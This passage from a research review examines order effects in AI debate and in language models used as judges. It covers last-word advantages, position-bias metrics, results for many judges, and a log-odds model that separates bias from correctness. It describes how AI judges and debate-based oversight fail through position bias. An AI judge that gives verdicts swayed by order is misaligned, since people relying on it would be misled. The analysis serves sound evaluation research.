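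Their own system uses a weaker model, GPT-3.5, to analyse the speeches one at a time, and then decides from the analyses. It picked Closing Opposition in 17 verdicts and Opening Opposition in 21, and named a winning team 52% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-4. Closing Opposition still spoke last in every debate, and only the judge and the method of reading had changed. This also suggests that much of GPT-4's preference for Closing Opposition comes from recency, or from difficulty with long texts, which a better method of reading can reduce.

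### One experiment finds an advantage and another finds no harm

Carro and colleagues tested the second speaker's advantage directly. Four language models debated 145 questions without an agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each debater spoke three times, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged the debates. Each pair of models debated every question twice, with each model opening once, which made 290 debates per pair.

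A judge with no preference would give the second debater about 145 wins out of 290, and the total would exceed 161 by chance only about one time in forty. In five of the six pairings, the second debater's total was far beyond what chance could plausibly produce. The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, though the second debater's estimated win rate was above 50% there too.

GPT-o3 was much the stronger debater in that pairing and won 76% of the time, so speaking order could decide fewer debates. This can explain only a little of the difference, because a preference that gave the second speaker 180 wins between equal opponents would still give about 171 in such an uneven match. The exception may be partly chance, or the last word may help less against some opponents than others.

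A more serious problem is that the debater who opened also chose which side to defend. Before choosing, it read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with the model's own beliefs. The models often switched sides to please this imaginary judge, but the real judge was not given this personality and was told only to be objective. The opener was therefore often defending a position it had previously rejected, and the same study found that models argue less persuasively when they do this.

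Letting each model open once doesn't solve this. If both models choose the same side when they open, the second speaker always defends the other. The judge also had strong preferences between the sides. Across the twelve sequential debates on a question, it gave the same answer 86% of the time on average, whichever model defended it. If openers tended to choose the side the judge favored less, the second debater would win more often even if speaking last gave no advantage.

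The researchers could have separated the two by assigning the sides at random and having each model defend each side from both speaking positions. Both models did defend both sides in the simultaneous debates, but those have no last word. The experiment shows that the second debater had an advantage, but not how much of it came from speaking second.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, used questions with known answers and compared sequential with simultaneous debates. They found no significant difference in how often the judges were right and concluded that the possible asymmetry was unimportant.

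Both results can be true, because one is about who wins and the other about how often the judge is right. When chance decides which side is correct, a preference for the second speaker helps the correct side in half the debates and hurts it in the other half. In the first row of the invented example above, accuracy was 78% in one speaking order and 61% in the other, but the average was 69%, less than one point below the 70% the judge would have achieved without any last-word advantage.

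Only a very large experiment could detect such a small change. Kenton and colleagues drew 1,152 questions, 128 from each of nine datasets. With that many verdicts, chance typically moves an accuracy of 70% by about 1.4 points in either direction, so a preference that moved individual verdicts by 17 points could easily have gone unnoticed in the average accuracy.

It is also possible that their judges had little preference for the second speaker. The models and questions were different, and a judge may lean more on the last speech when neither side is clearly right. But unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the judges ignored the last word, because accuracy could also stay the same if they rewarded it equally on both sides. In that case, some debaters would lose because they spoke first.

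*Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) provides better evidence that a judge can be nearly unaffected by which side speaks first. In its system, copies of GPT-4o debate whether a news story is real or fake. The sides give opening statements, rebut each other, debate freely and make closing statements. One judge then writes a neutral summary, and five others each divide seven points between the sides for qualities such as factual accuracy and the reliability of sources.

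The researchers reversed which side spoke first on 200 stories, and the verdict changed on 12. In a separate test, they kept the order but replaced the names "Affirmative" and "Negative" with "Supporter" and "Skeptic", and the verdict changed on 9. Since this harmless-looking change had almost as large an effect, much of the variation after reversing the order may have been random. The published counts also don't show whether moving to second place tended to help a side.

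The summary, the separate scores and the closing statements could each have limited the effect of order, but Han and colleagues didn't test which of them did. Order may also have mattered less for these stories than it does for moral dilemmas, because the full system classified about 82% of the stories correctly.

### When the speakers are also the voters

Speaking first can be an advantage when the participants, rather than a judge, decide the answer. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, put one stronger language model in a group with two copies of a weaker one. The three took turns answering a multiple-choice question for four rounds, and the majority of their last answers became the group's answer. The stronger model spoke either before both weaker ones or after them. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on about 800 questions in science, mathematics and other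 subjects.

They measured influence on questions where the stronger and weaker models had answered differently on their own and the group then chose one of those two answers.

| | Stronger model speaks first | Stronger model speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which its answer prevailed | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| Group accuracy | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Most of this effect comes from influence on the other speakers. Only the model that opens the first round answers independently, since the others have already read at least one answer. When the stronger model goes first, the two weaker ones read its reasoning before they answer. When it goes last, the second weak model has already read the first one's answer, and the stronger model may face two opponents that agree with each other.

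Having the last word is of little use here because the other two models have already cast their final votes by the time the stronger model makes its final speech. In a debate with a judge, the judge decides after the last speech. The debaters also usually have fixed sides, so speaking early can't win an opponent over. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that a judge favours the second debater.

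Xu and colleagues also tested whether the stronger model was conceding too easily by instructing it to be less agreeable when it spoke last. Its answer then prevailed about 10 percentage points more often, and group accuracy rose by 1.6 points. This fits the idea that speaking late pressures a model to conform. However, when they also told the weaker models to be more agreeable, the stronger model gained still more influence and accuracy fell slightly, evidently because the weaker models had something useful to contribute. Even with the stronger model last, the group did better than that model alone, which scored 62.3%.

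The effect of speaking first may also fade in a longer discussion. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had copies of a small model, Llama 3.2, play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American in all six speaking orders. In the opening statements and early rounds, all three tended to express more right-leaning views when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning views when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, after ten rounds, the order made little difference. The study used another model to rate the speakers' own attitudes, and the debates had no verdict.

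### Changing the format

An organiser can remove the last word by making the debate simultaneous, but then both closing speeches go unanswered. The 1931 side can suggest that the ceremony marked a reopening, and the 1934 side has no chance to ask for evidence of an earlier opening. The format treats the debaters equally, but it gives each of them one chance to make an unsupported claim without being challenged.

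The debate format can also change which debater seems better. On the rating scale that Carro and colleagues used, where 0 is average, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than GPT-4o in sequential debates (−54 versus −60) but lower in simultaneous ones (−88 versus −35). The researchers also assigned sides differently in the two formats, so the last word may not be responsible for the change.

Alternating which side opens still lets the debaters reply to each other. If each side speaks last in half of a large set of debates, neither gains overall, but one side still has the advantage in each debate. Holding each debate twice, with a different opener each time, gives both sides the last word but doubles the work. If each side wins when it speaks last, the organiser learns that the order mattered but not which side is right.

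Organisers can also change who speaks first from round to round within a debate. If A opens the first round and B opens the second, the speeches run A, B, B, A, so B speaks twice in a row and A speaks both first and last. Closing arguments in United States federal criminal trials also give one side the first and last word. The prosecution argues, the defence replies, and the prosecution rebuts. The usual justification is that the last word compensates the prosecution for the harder task of bearing the burden of proof. An organiser who randomly chooses which side defends the correct answer has no such reason to favour one side.

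A narrower remedy is to allow a last speech but ban new claims in it. British Parliamentary debating has this rule for its final speaker, and courts generally expect a prosecutor's rebuttal to stick to points the defence has raised. The rule suits judges who know little about the subject, because they can check the transcript to see whether a claim is new. If the 1934 side ends by citing a builder's ledger that nobody has mentioned, the judge can ignore it.

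A rule against new facts is harder to apply to replies. When the 1934 side explains that the plaque gives the date of the first stone, it answers its opponent but also states a new fact. A strict rule would exclude this explanation, which is the best argument in the debate. A looser rule that allows new facts in replies would also let the 1931 side invent a reopening, as long as it did so while discussing the minutes.

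In 2001 the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein asked which rules would lead to the fewest mistakes if a judge had time to hear only two arguments. In their example, each of five equally important facts favours one side or the other, and the side with more facts should win. Both debaters know all the facts, but each can cite only those that favour their own side. If one debater presents both arguments, the best rule gives the wrong verdict in four of the 32 possible combinations of facts. If one debater cites a fact and the other replies, the best rule is wrong in only three. If they argue simultaneously, it is wrong in more than three.

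Their sequential rule works because the listener decides in advance which replies will count. For instance, if the first debater cites fact 1, the second can win only by citing fact 2, and if the first cites fact 3, the second needs fact 4. If the second debater can't give the required reply, the listener learns that the missing fact favours the first. The last word therefore helps only a debater who has the right answer available. The result depends on debaters being unable to lie, which a judge in AI debate can't assume. Still, it suggests that a judge should give the last speech credit only for answering the point before it.

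An organiser could also combine these remedies by having the debaters take turns for most of the debate, so that each could answer specific points, and then write short closing statements simultaneously, using only claims already in the transcript. Neither debater would have the last word or be able to save a new claim for the end. One side would still make the last reply before the closing statements, so the other would need room to answer it in its statement, and a judge would have to decide whether that answer made a new claim.

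## Position bias in language models that compare two answers

Swapping two answers can change a language model's verdict because of their order, their labels or chance. Researchers often report the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. They can't tell from this figure alone which of these caused the changes, or whether the judge favors one position.

### Three measures and the faults they catch

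Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, measured three properties separately. *Repetition stability* is how often a judge gives the same verdict on exactly the same prompt. They ran each prompt three times, took the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, and averaged those shares. *Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. *Preference fairness* measures how far the judge favors one position over the other in the remaining pairs, where its choice changed with the order. If the judge can't call a tie, each such change means that it picked the same position both times, either first or second.

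The fairness score runs from −1 to 1. Shi and colleagues multiply the number of reversals toward each position by that position's share of all reversals, subtract one product from the other, and rescale the result. If *n*<sub>1</sub> reversals go to the first position and *n*<sub>2</sub> to the second, the difference is

(*n*<sub>2</sub>² − *n*<sub>1</sub>²)/(*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>) = *n*<sub>2</sub> − *n*<sub>1</sub>,

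so for *n* pairs without ties the score is simply (*n*<sub>2</sub> − *n*<sub>1</sub>)/*n*. It is −1 for a judge that always picks the first position and 1 for one that always picks the second. A score of 0 means that the reversals balance or that there are none.

Suppose three judges each see 100 pairs in both orders, and one answer in each pair is correct. The figures for the coin are averages.

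| | Always picks the first answer | Flips a coin | Consistent but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition stability over three runs | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Pairs with the same answer picked in both orders | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Pairs with the first position picked twice | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Pairs with the second position picked twice | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Preference fairness | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts out of 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

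A test that only repeats prompts would give the first judge a perfect score, even though it ignores the answers. Measuring consistency or fairness would reveal the problem. The coin appears perfectly fair, and its consistency of 50% could also come from a judge that picks the same answer in either order for half the pairs and picks the first position for the rest. Repetition stability distinguishes the two. The coin's repetition stability is 75% rather than 50% because at least two of any three flips must match. The third judge passes every test that doesn't use the correct answers, even though it might, for example, always pick the longer text.

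A consistency of 50% is the chance level only if the judge can't call a tie. *mimeo* (2026), which tested how well AI agents take on skills from experts' public writing, gives this as a reason not to compare consistency with 50%. A judge that answers at random, picking each position 40% of the time and calling a tie the other 20%, would give matching verdicts on only 36% of pairs.

### Fifteen judges, 22 tasks

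*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) traces the discovery of position bias to Wang and colleagues and to Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the MT-Bench questions for chatbots in 2023. Both groups found that swapping the order of two answers could change a model's verdict. Wang's group also noticed in 2023 that this happened more often when the answers had similar scores. Zheng's group counted reversals as ties, and many later studies did the same.

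These early tests did not show whether the reversals were just noise, or how much they varied between judges. Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, all now old. For MT-Bench's 80 questions, the judges compared answers from 30 models with answers from one fixed model, Vicuna-13B. For 112 questions from DevBench, a software-development benchmark, they compared the work of ten models with work by people. The judges gave over 150,000 verdicts across the two benchmarks' 22 tasks.

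| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench fairness | DevBench consistency | DevBench fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 0.01 | 76% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 57% | 0.30 | 66% | −0.05 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 0.18 | 23% | 0.75 |

These six judges span the full range on both benchmarks, apart from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which failed to give a usable verdict on 96% of the DevBench prompts.

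Chance alone does not explain the reversals. GPT-4o gave practically the same verdict every time it saw the same MT-Bench prompt, with a repetition stability of 1.00, yet it reversed its choice on 24% of pairs after a swap. Its fairness score of −0.12 means that about 18 of every 24 reversals favored the first position and 6 favored the second. For a less stable judge, the stability score gives an estimate of how many changes would occur by chance. If a judge has two possible verdicts and a stability of *S* over three runs, two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2(1 − *S*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a stability of 0.96 on MT-Bench, would change its verdict on about 8% of pairs by chance, but it changed its verdict on 18% after a swap.

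High consistency didn't guarantee fairness. On DevBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its choice on 76% of pairs, but its score of 0.22 implies that nearly all its reversals favoured the second position. Claude 3 Haiku reversed its choice on 77% of DevBench pairs, also almost always in favour of the second position. The favoured position also changed with the task. Gemini 1.0 Pro clearly favoured the second position on MT-Bench and slightly favoured the first on DevBench.

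Shi and colleagues found in a regression that the judge, the models that wrote the answers and the task all helped predict consistency, while the length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt added little. The judges also differed on individual pairs even when their averages were similar. At least 12 of the 15 judges agreed on more than half of the MT-Bench pairs. Fewer than 2% of the pairs had no majority verdict, and these were the most prone to position bias. With three answers instead of two, consistency fell most for the weaker judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 70% to 34%, and GPT-4o's from 76% to 68%.

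### Close pairs reverse most often

Judges reversed their choices more often when the answers were about equally good, which was the strongest pattern in this experiment. Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap from the judge's own verdicts. They gave a model one point for each pair it won in both orders and half a point for each tie or reversal, then divided the total by the number of pairs to get a win rate. The gap is the distance between this win rate and one half.

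Part of the result follows from how the gap is defined. If a judge reverses its choice on every pair, the win rate is one half and the gap is 0, even if one model's answers are far better. A gap of 0.4 is possible only if the judge is consistent on at least 80% of pairs. Small gaps would therefore tend to go with low consistency even if quality had no influence.

Brocai and Becker avoided this problem by taking the gap from human ratings. They used 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. Six small models judged pairs from each collection in both orders. The table compares the quarter of pairs that people rated closest with the quarter they rated furthest apart.

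| Judge | Readability, close pairs | Readability, far pairs | Essays, close pairs | Essays, far pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |

All six judges were more consistent on the pairs with the larger quality gap in both collections, so the gap matters even when the judge doesn't help measure it.

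A fixed preference for one position is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the position preference *b* in the log-odds equation from *DIAL* is 1. With two equally good answers, the judge picks whichever comes first 73% of the time, and picks the same answer in both orders only 39% of the time. With the same preference, if one answer scores 3 higher, the judge picks it 98% of the time when it comes first and 88% when it comes second, so it picks the same answer in both orders 87% of the time. A low consistency score may therefore depend more on the pairs than on the judge, and scores from studies that use different pairs aren't directly comparable.

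Brocai and Becker conclude that people worry too much about overall consistency. Gemma 3 4B kept its choice on only 22% of the readability pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but the rankings from their verdicts matched the teachers' ranking about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, the quality of the ranking was closely related to consistency on far pairs but only weakly related to overall consistency.

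Twelve points is a small sample, and the argument depends on the judge seeing every pair in both orders, so that a verdict that flips with the order counts as a tie. It also assumes that the aim is to rank many texts. The pairs that are far apart don't help someone who needs a single verdict on two similar answers.

### Newer models on different material

Hard pairs are common in practice because developers often ask a judge to choose between several answers from one model. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested that case. They first had judges compare 1,120 pairs in both orders. The two verdicts didn't match on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. They then gave 13 judges 650 questions with six answers each, written by six models of very different ability in the easy version and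 all by Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version.

| Judge | Mismatched verdicts, easy version | Mismatched verdicts, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |

These figures include changes between a win and a tie. They also include random changes, because the judges ran at their default settings. The figures are therefore an upper limit on how many verdicts the order changed, and they don't show which position gained.

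Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including several from early 2026, with output randomness set to its minimum. They measured position bias as the distance between one half and the share of wins that went to the answer shown first, across both orders. Without ties, this equals half the size of the fairness score. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which therefore favoured one position about 69% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004. The measure doesn't show which position a judge favoured. Reversals toward opposite positions also cancel out, so a judge with a value near 0 may still reverse its verdicts often when the order is swapped.

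Qwen 3 8B behaves like a milder version of a judge that always picks the first answer. It had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992, but also the largest position bias. A developer who checked only repeatability would have chosen the most position-biased judge.

Norman and colleagues also compared how often 16 of the judges reversed their choices on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose harder questions have objectively correct answers. The median reversal rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed their choices less often on JudgeBench. Those two agreed with its answer key about 96% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o-mini. The strongest judges could evidently tell apart answers that the weaker ones found hard to separate, so the quality gap a judge perceives depends on the judge as well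 as on the answers.

Order still matters a great deal on pairs that are hard even for the strongest models. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. The descriptions were about 1,050 words long, and the edit typically changed 2% of the text. Models saw each of the 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to pick the sounder design each time, with their built-in reasoning turned on. Claude Opus 5, one of the two best models, was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs.

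| Judge | Pairs right in only one order | Share of 1,858 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 871 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 435 | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 261 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 258 | 14% |

When a model was right in only one order, the sound design usually came first in that order, which indicates a preference for the first position. The researchers had removed pairs that some of the models solved easily in both orders, so the rates would be lower on an unfiltered set. Even so, the order decided almost half of Opus 4.6's verdicts here, although the model had shown almost no overall preference for either position on MT-Bench.

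*BayesJudge* reports the most lopsided recent result. Three models compared summaries of the same news articles and answered with only a single letter. The table shows how many pairs had a different verdict after the summaries were swapped. The last column covers other mismatches, such as a tie in only one order.

| Judge | Verdicts that changed | First position both times | Second position both times | Other |
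|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The estimated preferences correspond to *b* values of about −4.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, where a negative value favours the second position. Between two equally good summaries, leaving out ties, these judges would pick the second about 99%, 76% and 55% of the time, respectively. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Flash is too small to distinguish from no preference. Newer models are not uniformly less biased, and two small, inexpensive models sold for similar work can differ widely.

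### Whether reasoning protects a judge

A judge that writes out its reasons might rely less on position, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) supports this. With a thinking mode switched on, judges kept their verdicts in 91% to 94% of cases under several kinds of irrelevant change, compared with 83% to 91% without it. A change in order was one of these, but the averages don't show its effect separately. Feng and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model with adjustable reasoning, became more consistent as they raised the reasoning setting from low to high, though they describe the gain as minor.

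*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the opposite in four small models that chose between economic options. When the prompt told the models to explain their reasoning first, the estimated position preference grew in three of them, for example from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen 3 8B it changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. Reasoning also generally made the models' choices more deterministic, which may explain part of the increase. The models were stating preferences rather than judging which of two answers was better, so the result suggests that reasoning could increase position bias in judges but does not directly measure that effect.

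*Tampered ML* shows how a position effect can persist even when a model reasons at length. A judge that is right in only one order might have guessed, picking the first design without noticing the flaw. To check, Ebadian and colleagues had another model compare the judges' reasons for these correct choices with a description of the flaw. In 85.5% of 8,781 cases, the judge had identified the right flaw for the right reason. The figure was 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, the most order-sensitive of the 19 judges they audited.

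These judges could usually find the flaw, but they recognised its importance in only one order. One model treated the exclusion of certain failures as a red flag when the sound design came first, but praised the same exclusion for isolating the effect under study when the sound design came second. The order had already affected the models' reasoning, so reasoning didn't correct for it.

Order affected a model's response even on pairs that it judged correctly in both orders. When the sound design came second, the Claude Opus models and GPT-5.5 tended to reason for longer and express less confidence. A developer who measured only changes in the verdict would miss this effect, which could matter on a slightly harder pair.

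### Where the preference comes from

Language models process text as a series of tokens, and most use causal attention, which means each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In the footbridge dispute, if the plaque comes first, the model processes the plaque's date without access to the council minutes, then processes the minutes with access to the plaque. So before the model starts on its verdict, the first answer can already influence how it represents the second, but not the other way round.

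Position encoding is the other proposed cause. It gives the model each token's position, and common versions tend to strengthen the connection between nearby tokens. This could favour the second answer, which is closer to the verdict. But causal attention could favour the first answer, because every later token can draw on it. The same design could therefore produce a preference for either position, depending on which influence is stronger.

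The best evidence that causal attention and position encoding affect verdicts comes from changing them. Shi and colleagues cite work that eliminated position bias by modifying both. This shows that the bias depends on these components, but not that they create the preference for one position. Removing a model's information about order would eliminate the bias even if another part of the model turned that information into a preference.

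The asymmetry in *Tampered ML* fits the causal-attention explanation. Ebadian and colleagues suspect that reading the flawed design first distorts a model's assessment of the sound one. However, a reasoning model can draw on both designs while generating its reasoning, so causal attention alone doesn't explain why the distortion persists.

These components also can't alone determine which position a judge favours, because the same model can favour opposite positions on different material. In Brocai and Becker's experiment, 97% of GPT-5.4-mini's reversals on the readability texts went to the first position, and 97% of its reversals on the essays went to the second. Both Ministral models switched in the same way, but the Gemma models preferred the first position in both collections. Other models also behave differently from test to test.

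| Judge | In one test | In another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | The second position in 273 of 300 clear reversals, on news summaries | The first position on 21 of 29 questions |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The second position in 794 of 795 clear reversals, on news summaries | A lean of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, direction unknown |
| Grok 4.6 | 60% consistent when judging quality | 93% consistent on the same experiment's alignment question |

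The 29 questions come from *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), and the figures for Grok 4.6 from *mimeo*. Twenty-nine questions are a small sample, though a split of 21 to 8 would arise by chance only about one time in forty. The effect of order may depend on what the judge is asked as well as on the texts, since Grok 4.6's verdicts on alignment hardly changed with the order, while those on quality often did.

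Differences in the prompt may explain some of this. Shi and colleagues, *BayesJudge* and *Tampered ML* all labelled the first text A and the second B, so some of the apparent preference for a position may be a preference for a letter. In the multiple-choice experiments described earlier, letters caused much of the imbalance. The judge's instructions also varied, from answering with a single letter in *BayesJudge* to reasoning at length in *Tampered ML*.

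A judge may also change its standards from one comparison to the next. Feng and colleagues had models write their criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, and mismatched verdicts fell by 16.1%. Fixing the criteria removes one way the order of the answers could influence what the judge looks for. Most of the mismatches remained, so unstable standards can explain only part of the problem.

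Training probably matters too, since models with similar designs learn from different examples. *EigenBench* (2025), which has language models compare one another's answers, found that Claude 3 Haiku favoured the last answer and GPT-4.1 Nano the first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini were less biased. Claude 3 Haiku also favoured the second position on both of Shi and colleagues' benchmarks, so some models have a fairly persistent bias. But none of these experiments varied the training alone. Nobody can yet predict from a model's design which position it will favour, so developers have to measure it with the prompt and material they intend to use.

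### People who compare pairs of answers

Researchers have measured this bias far less often in people doing the same job than in language models. Feng and colleagues came closest when they had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 questions from the easy and hard versions of their test.

| | Mismatched verdicts, easy version | Mismatched verdicts, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |
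| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |

However, the students' figures don't measure position bias. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of a pair to different students so that nobody would remember their first verdict. A mismatch could therefore come from the order or from two students disagreeing about the answers. According to the same study, people agreed with one another only 63% of the time on MT-Bench, so ordinary disagreement could account for all of the students' mismatches. Each language model's verdicts, by contrast, were compared only with its own earlier ones.

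Several other collections of human preferences can't fill the gap. In *BayesJudge*, people scored each summary separately on a five-point scale and the researchers then turned the scores into wins, losses and ties, so the raters never saw a pair of summaries presented as A and B. In *Tampered ML*, experts saw the two designs in random order, but the purpose was to check whether the inserted flaws were real, and highlighting showed them exactly where the texts differed.

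A better experiment would randomly assign many people to see a pair of answers in one order or the other and count how often each position wins. If the first answer won 55% of the time across both orders, differences in taste couldn't explain it, because they would favour both positions equally. The experiment would also show whether order affects people more when the answers are close in quality, as it does language models. Until someone runs it on a large scale, the experiments on persuasion are the best guide to human order effects, though their readers mostly read opposing arguments on one issue instead of two answers to the same question.

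## The size of position effects beside the correctness signal

A judge that prefers one position can still be useful if it responds more strongly to which side is right than to position. Consistency and fairness scores don't show this because they don't use the correct answers. Researchers who know the answers can find out by measuring how often the judge is right when the correct side comes first and how often it is right when the correct side comes second.

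### Two numbers for each judge

The calculation that gave an order effect of 0.45 and a correctness signal of 0.08 for the detective debates works for any judge who chooses between two sides. With *b* for position bias and *c* for the correctness signal, the log-odds of picking the first side are

*b* + *c* when the first side is correct, and

*b* − *c* when the first side is wrong.

Studies usually publish accuracy instead of the share of verdicts that went to the first side. Let *a*<sub>1</sub> be the judge's accuracy when the correct side comes first and *a*<sub>2</sub> its accuracy when the correct side comes second. The log-odds of *a*<sub>1</sub> are *b* + *c*. Those of *a*<sub>2</sub> are *c* − *b*, because a right verdict is then a vote against the first side. As before, half the sum gives the correctness signal and half the difference gives the bias:

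*c* = ½ [ln(*a*<sub>1</sub>/(1−*a*<sub>1</sub>)) + ln(*a*<sub>2</sub>/(1−*a*<sub>2</sub>))]

*b* = ½ [ln(*a*<sub>1</sub>/(1−*a*<sub>1</sub>)) − ln(*a*<sub>2</sub>/(1−*a*<sub>2</sub>))]

A negative *b* means that the judge prefers the second position.

Suppose four judges decide many disputes like the one about the footbridge. All four have a correctness signal of 1, which on its own would make them right 73% of the time, but they differ in position bias.

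| Position bias | Accuracy, correct side first | Accuracy, correct side second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 62% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% |

When a judge's bias toward the first side equals the correctness signal, the judge is right only half the time when the correct side comes second. When the bias is larger, the judge usually picks the first side even if that side is wrong. Position therefore outweighs correctness when a judge's accuracy falls below 50% in one of the two orders, which can be checked without logarithms.

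If both orders are equally common and average accuracy is above 75%, accuracy can't be below 50% in either order, because even a perfect score in the other order couldn't raise the average that far. If the average is below 75%, accuracy in one order could be below 50%. A judge that averages 61% might be right 61% of the time in both orders, or its accuracy might differ between them as in the bottom row of the table.

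### Readers of detective debates

In the detective debates, readers had to open the speeches in order, so they all saw side A's case first. Side A accused the true culprit for 179 readers and an innocent suspect for 190. With groups of this size, chance could move either estimate by about 0.2 in either direction, which puts the order effect between 0.24 and 0.66 and the correctness signal between −0.13 and 0.29. Since the correctness signal could be zero, the five-to-one ratio between the two estimates is unreliable. But the figures show that the debates gave these readers very little help in finding the culprit.

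Part of the reason is that Liu and colleagues made the task hard. The stories come from the website 5-Minute Mystery, whose readers vote on whether each suspect is guilty, and the researchers paired the culprit with the innocent suspect those readers suspected most. Both debaters also had the same facts and could not invent any. Offering participants a 50-cent bonus for a right verdict didn't produce reliable judgments, and those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time.

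Seventy-two of the 369 readers saw a debate in which neither side used manipulative rhetoric. They were right 75% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 32% when it spoke second, which gives a position bias of about 0.9 and a correctness signal of about 0.2. Subtracting them from the total leaves 297 readers of manipulated debates, who were right about 60% of the time when the accusing side spoke first and 43% when it spoke second. Their position bias was about 0.33 and their correctness signal about 0.07. The rhetoric may have weakened the order effect by giving readers something else to respond to. However, the unmanipulated figures come from only four debates, one for each story.

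In the study's own regression, a rhetorical manipulation such as needless jargon or extra length moved the log-odds by 0.37 toward the side that used it, which was more than a debater gained from being right in these debates. The estimate for rhetoric is more secure than the one for order, because each story had versions with the manipulation on either side.

The order effect is harder to trust because the order never changed within a story, so the design doesn't separate the effect of position from the effect of the story. Liu and colleagues argue that their balanced design separates position from correctness, and it does stop the correct side from having a better position overall.

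The model shows what this does to the estimates. Let *c*<sub>1</sub> be the average correctness signal in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and *c*<sub>2</sub> the average in the two where that side spoke second. The accuracy of 63% then gives *c*<sub>1</sub> + *b*, and the accuracy of 41% gives *c*<sub>2</sub> − *b*. Half their sum is still the average correctness signal over all four stories, so the figure of 0.08 survives. Half their difference is

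*b* + ½(*c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub>),

which mixes position with difficulty. If the two stories with the correct side first had a signal of 0.53 and the others one of −0.36, the result would be exactly the same with no position bias at all.

Three sets of figures are relevant to whether the stories differed in this way. Human readers' accuracy on each story is based on the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The website votes compare how many people called the culprit guilty with how many called the rival guilty. The last column counts the verdicts of six language models, which judged all 17 versions of each debate.

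| Story | Culprit's accuser spoke | Human readers who were right | Culprit's share of the website's guilty votes | Language-model verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 84% | 51% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 53% | 34% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 86% | 71% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 58% | 56% |

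The two stories with the correct side first had the highest human accuracy. If order had no effect, this would still happen by chance one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two stories from four. That is far weaker evidence than the published probability of less than one in a thousand, which treats the 369 readers as separate tests of order when order varied only between the four stories. Accuracy also differed by 22 points between two stories with the same order, which is as large as the gap between the orders.

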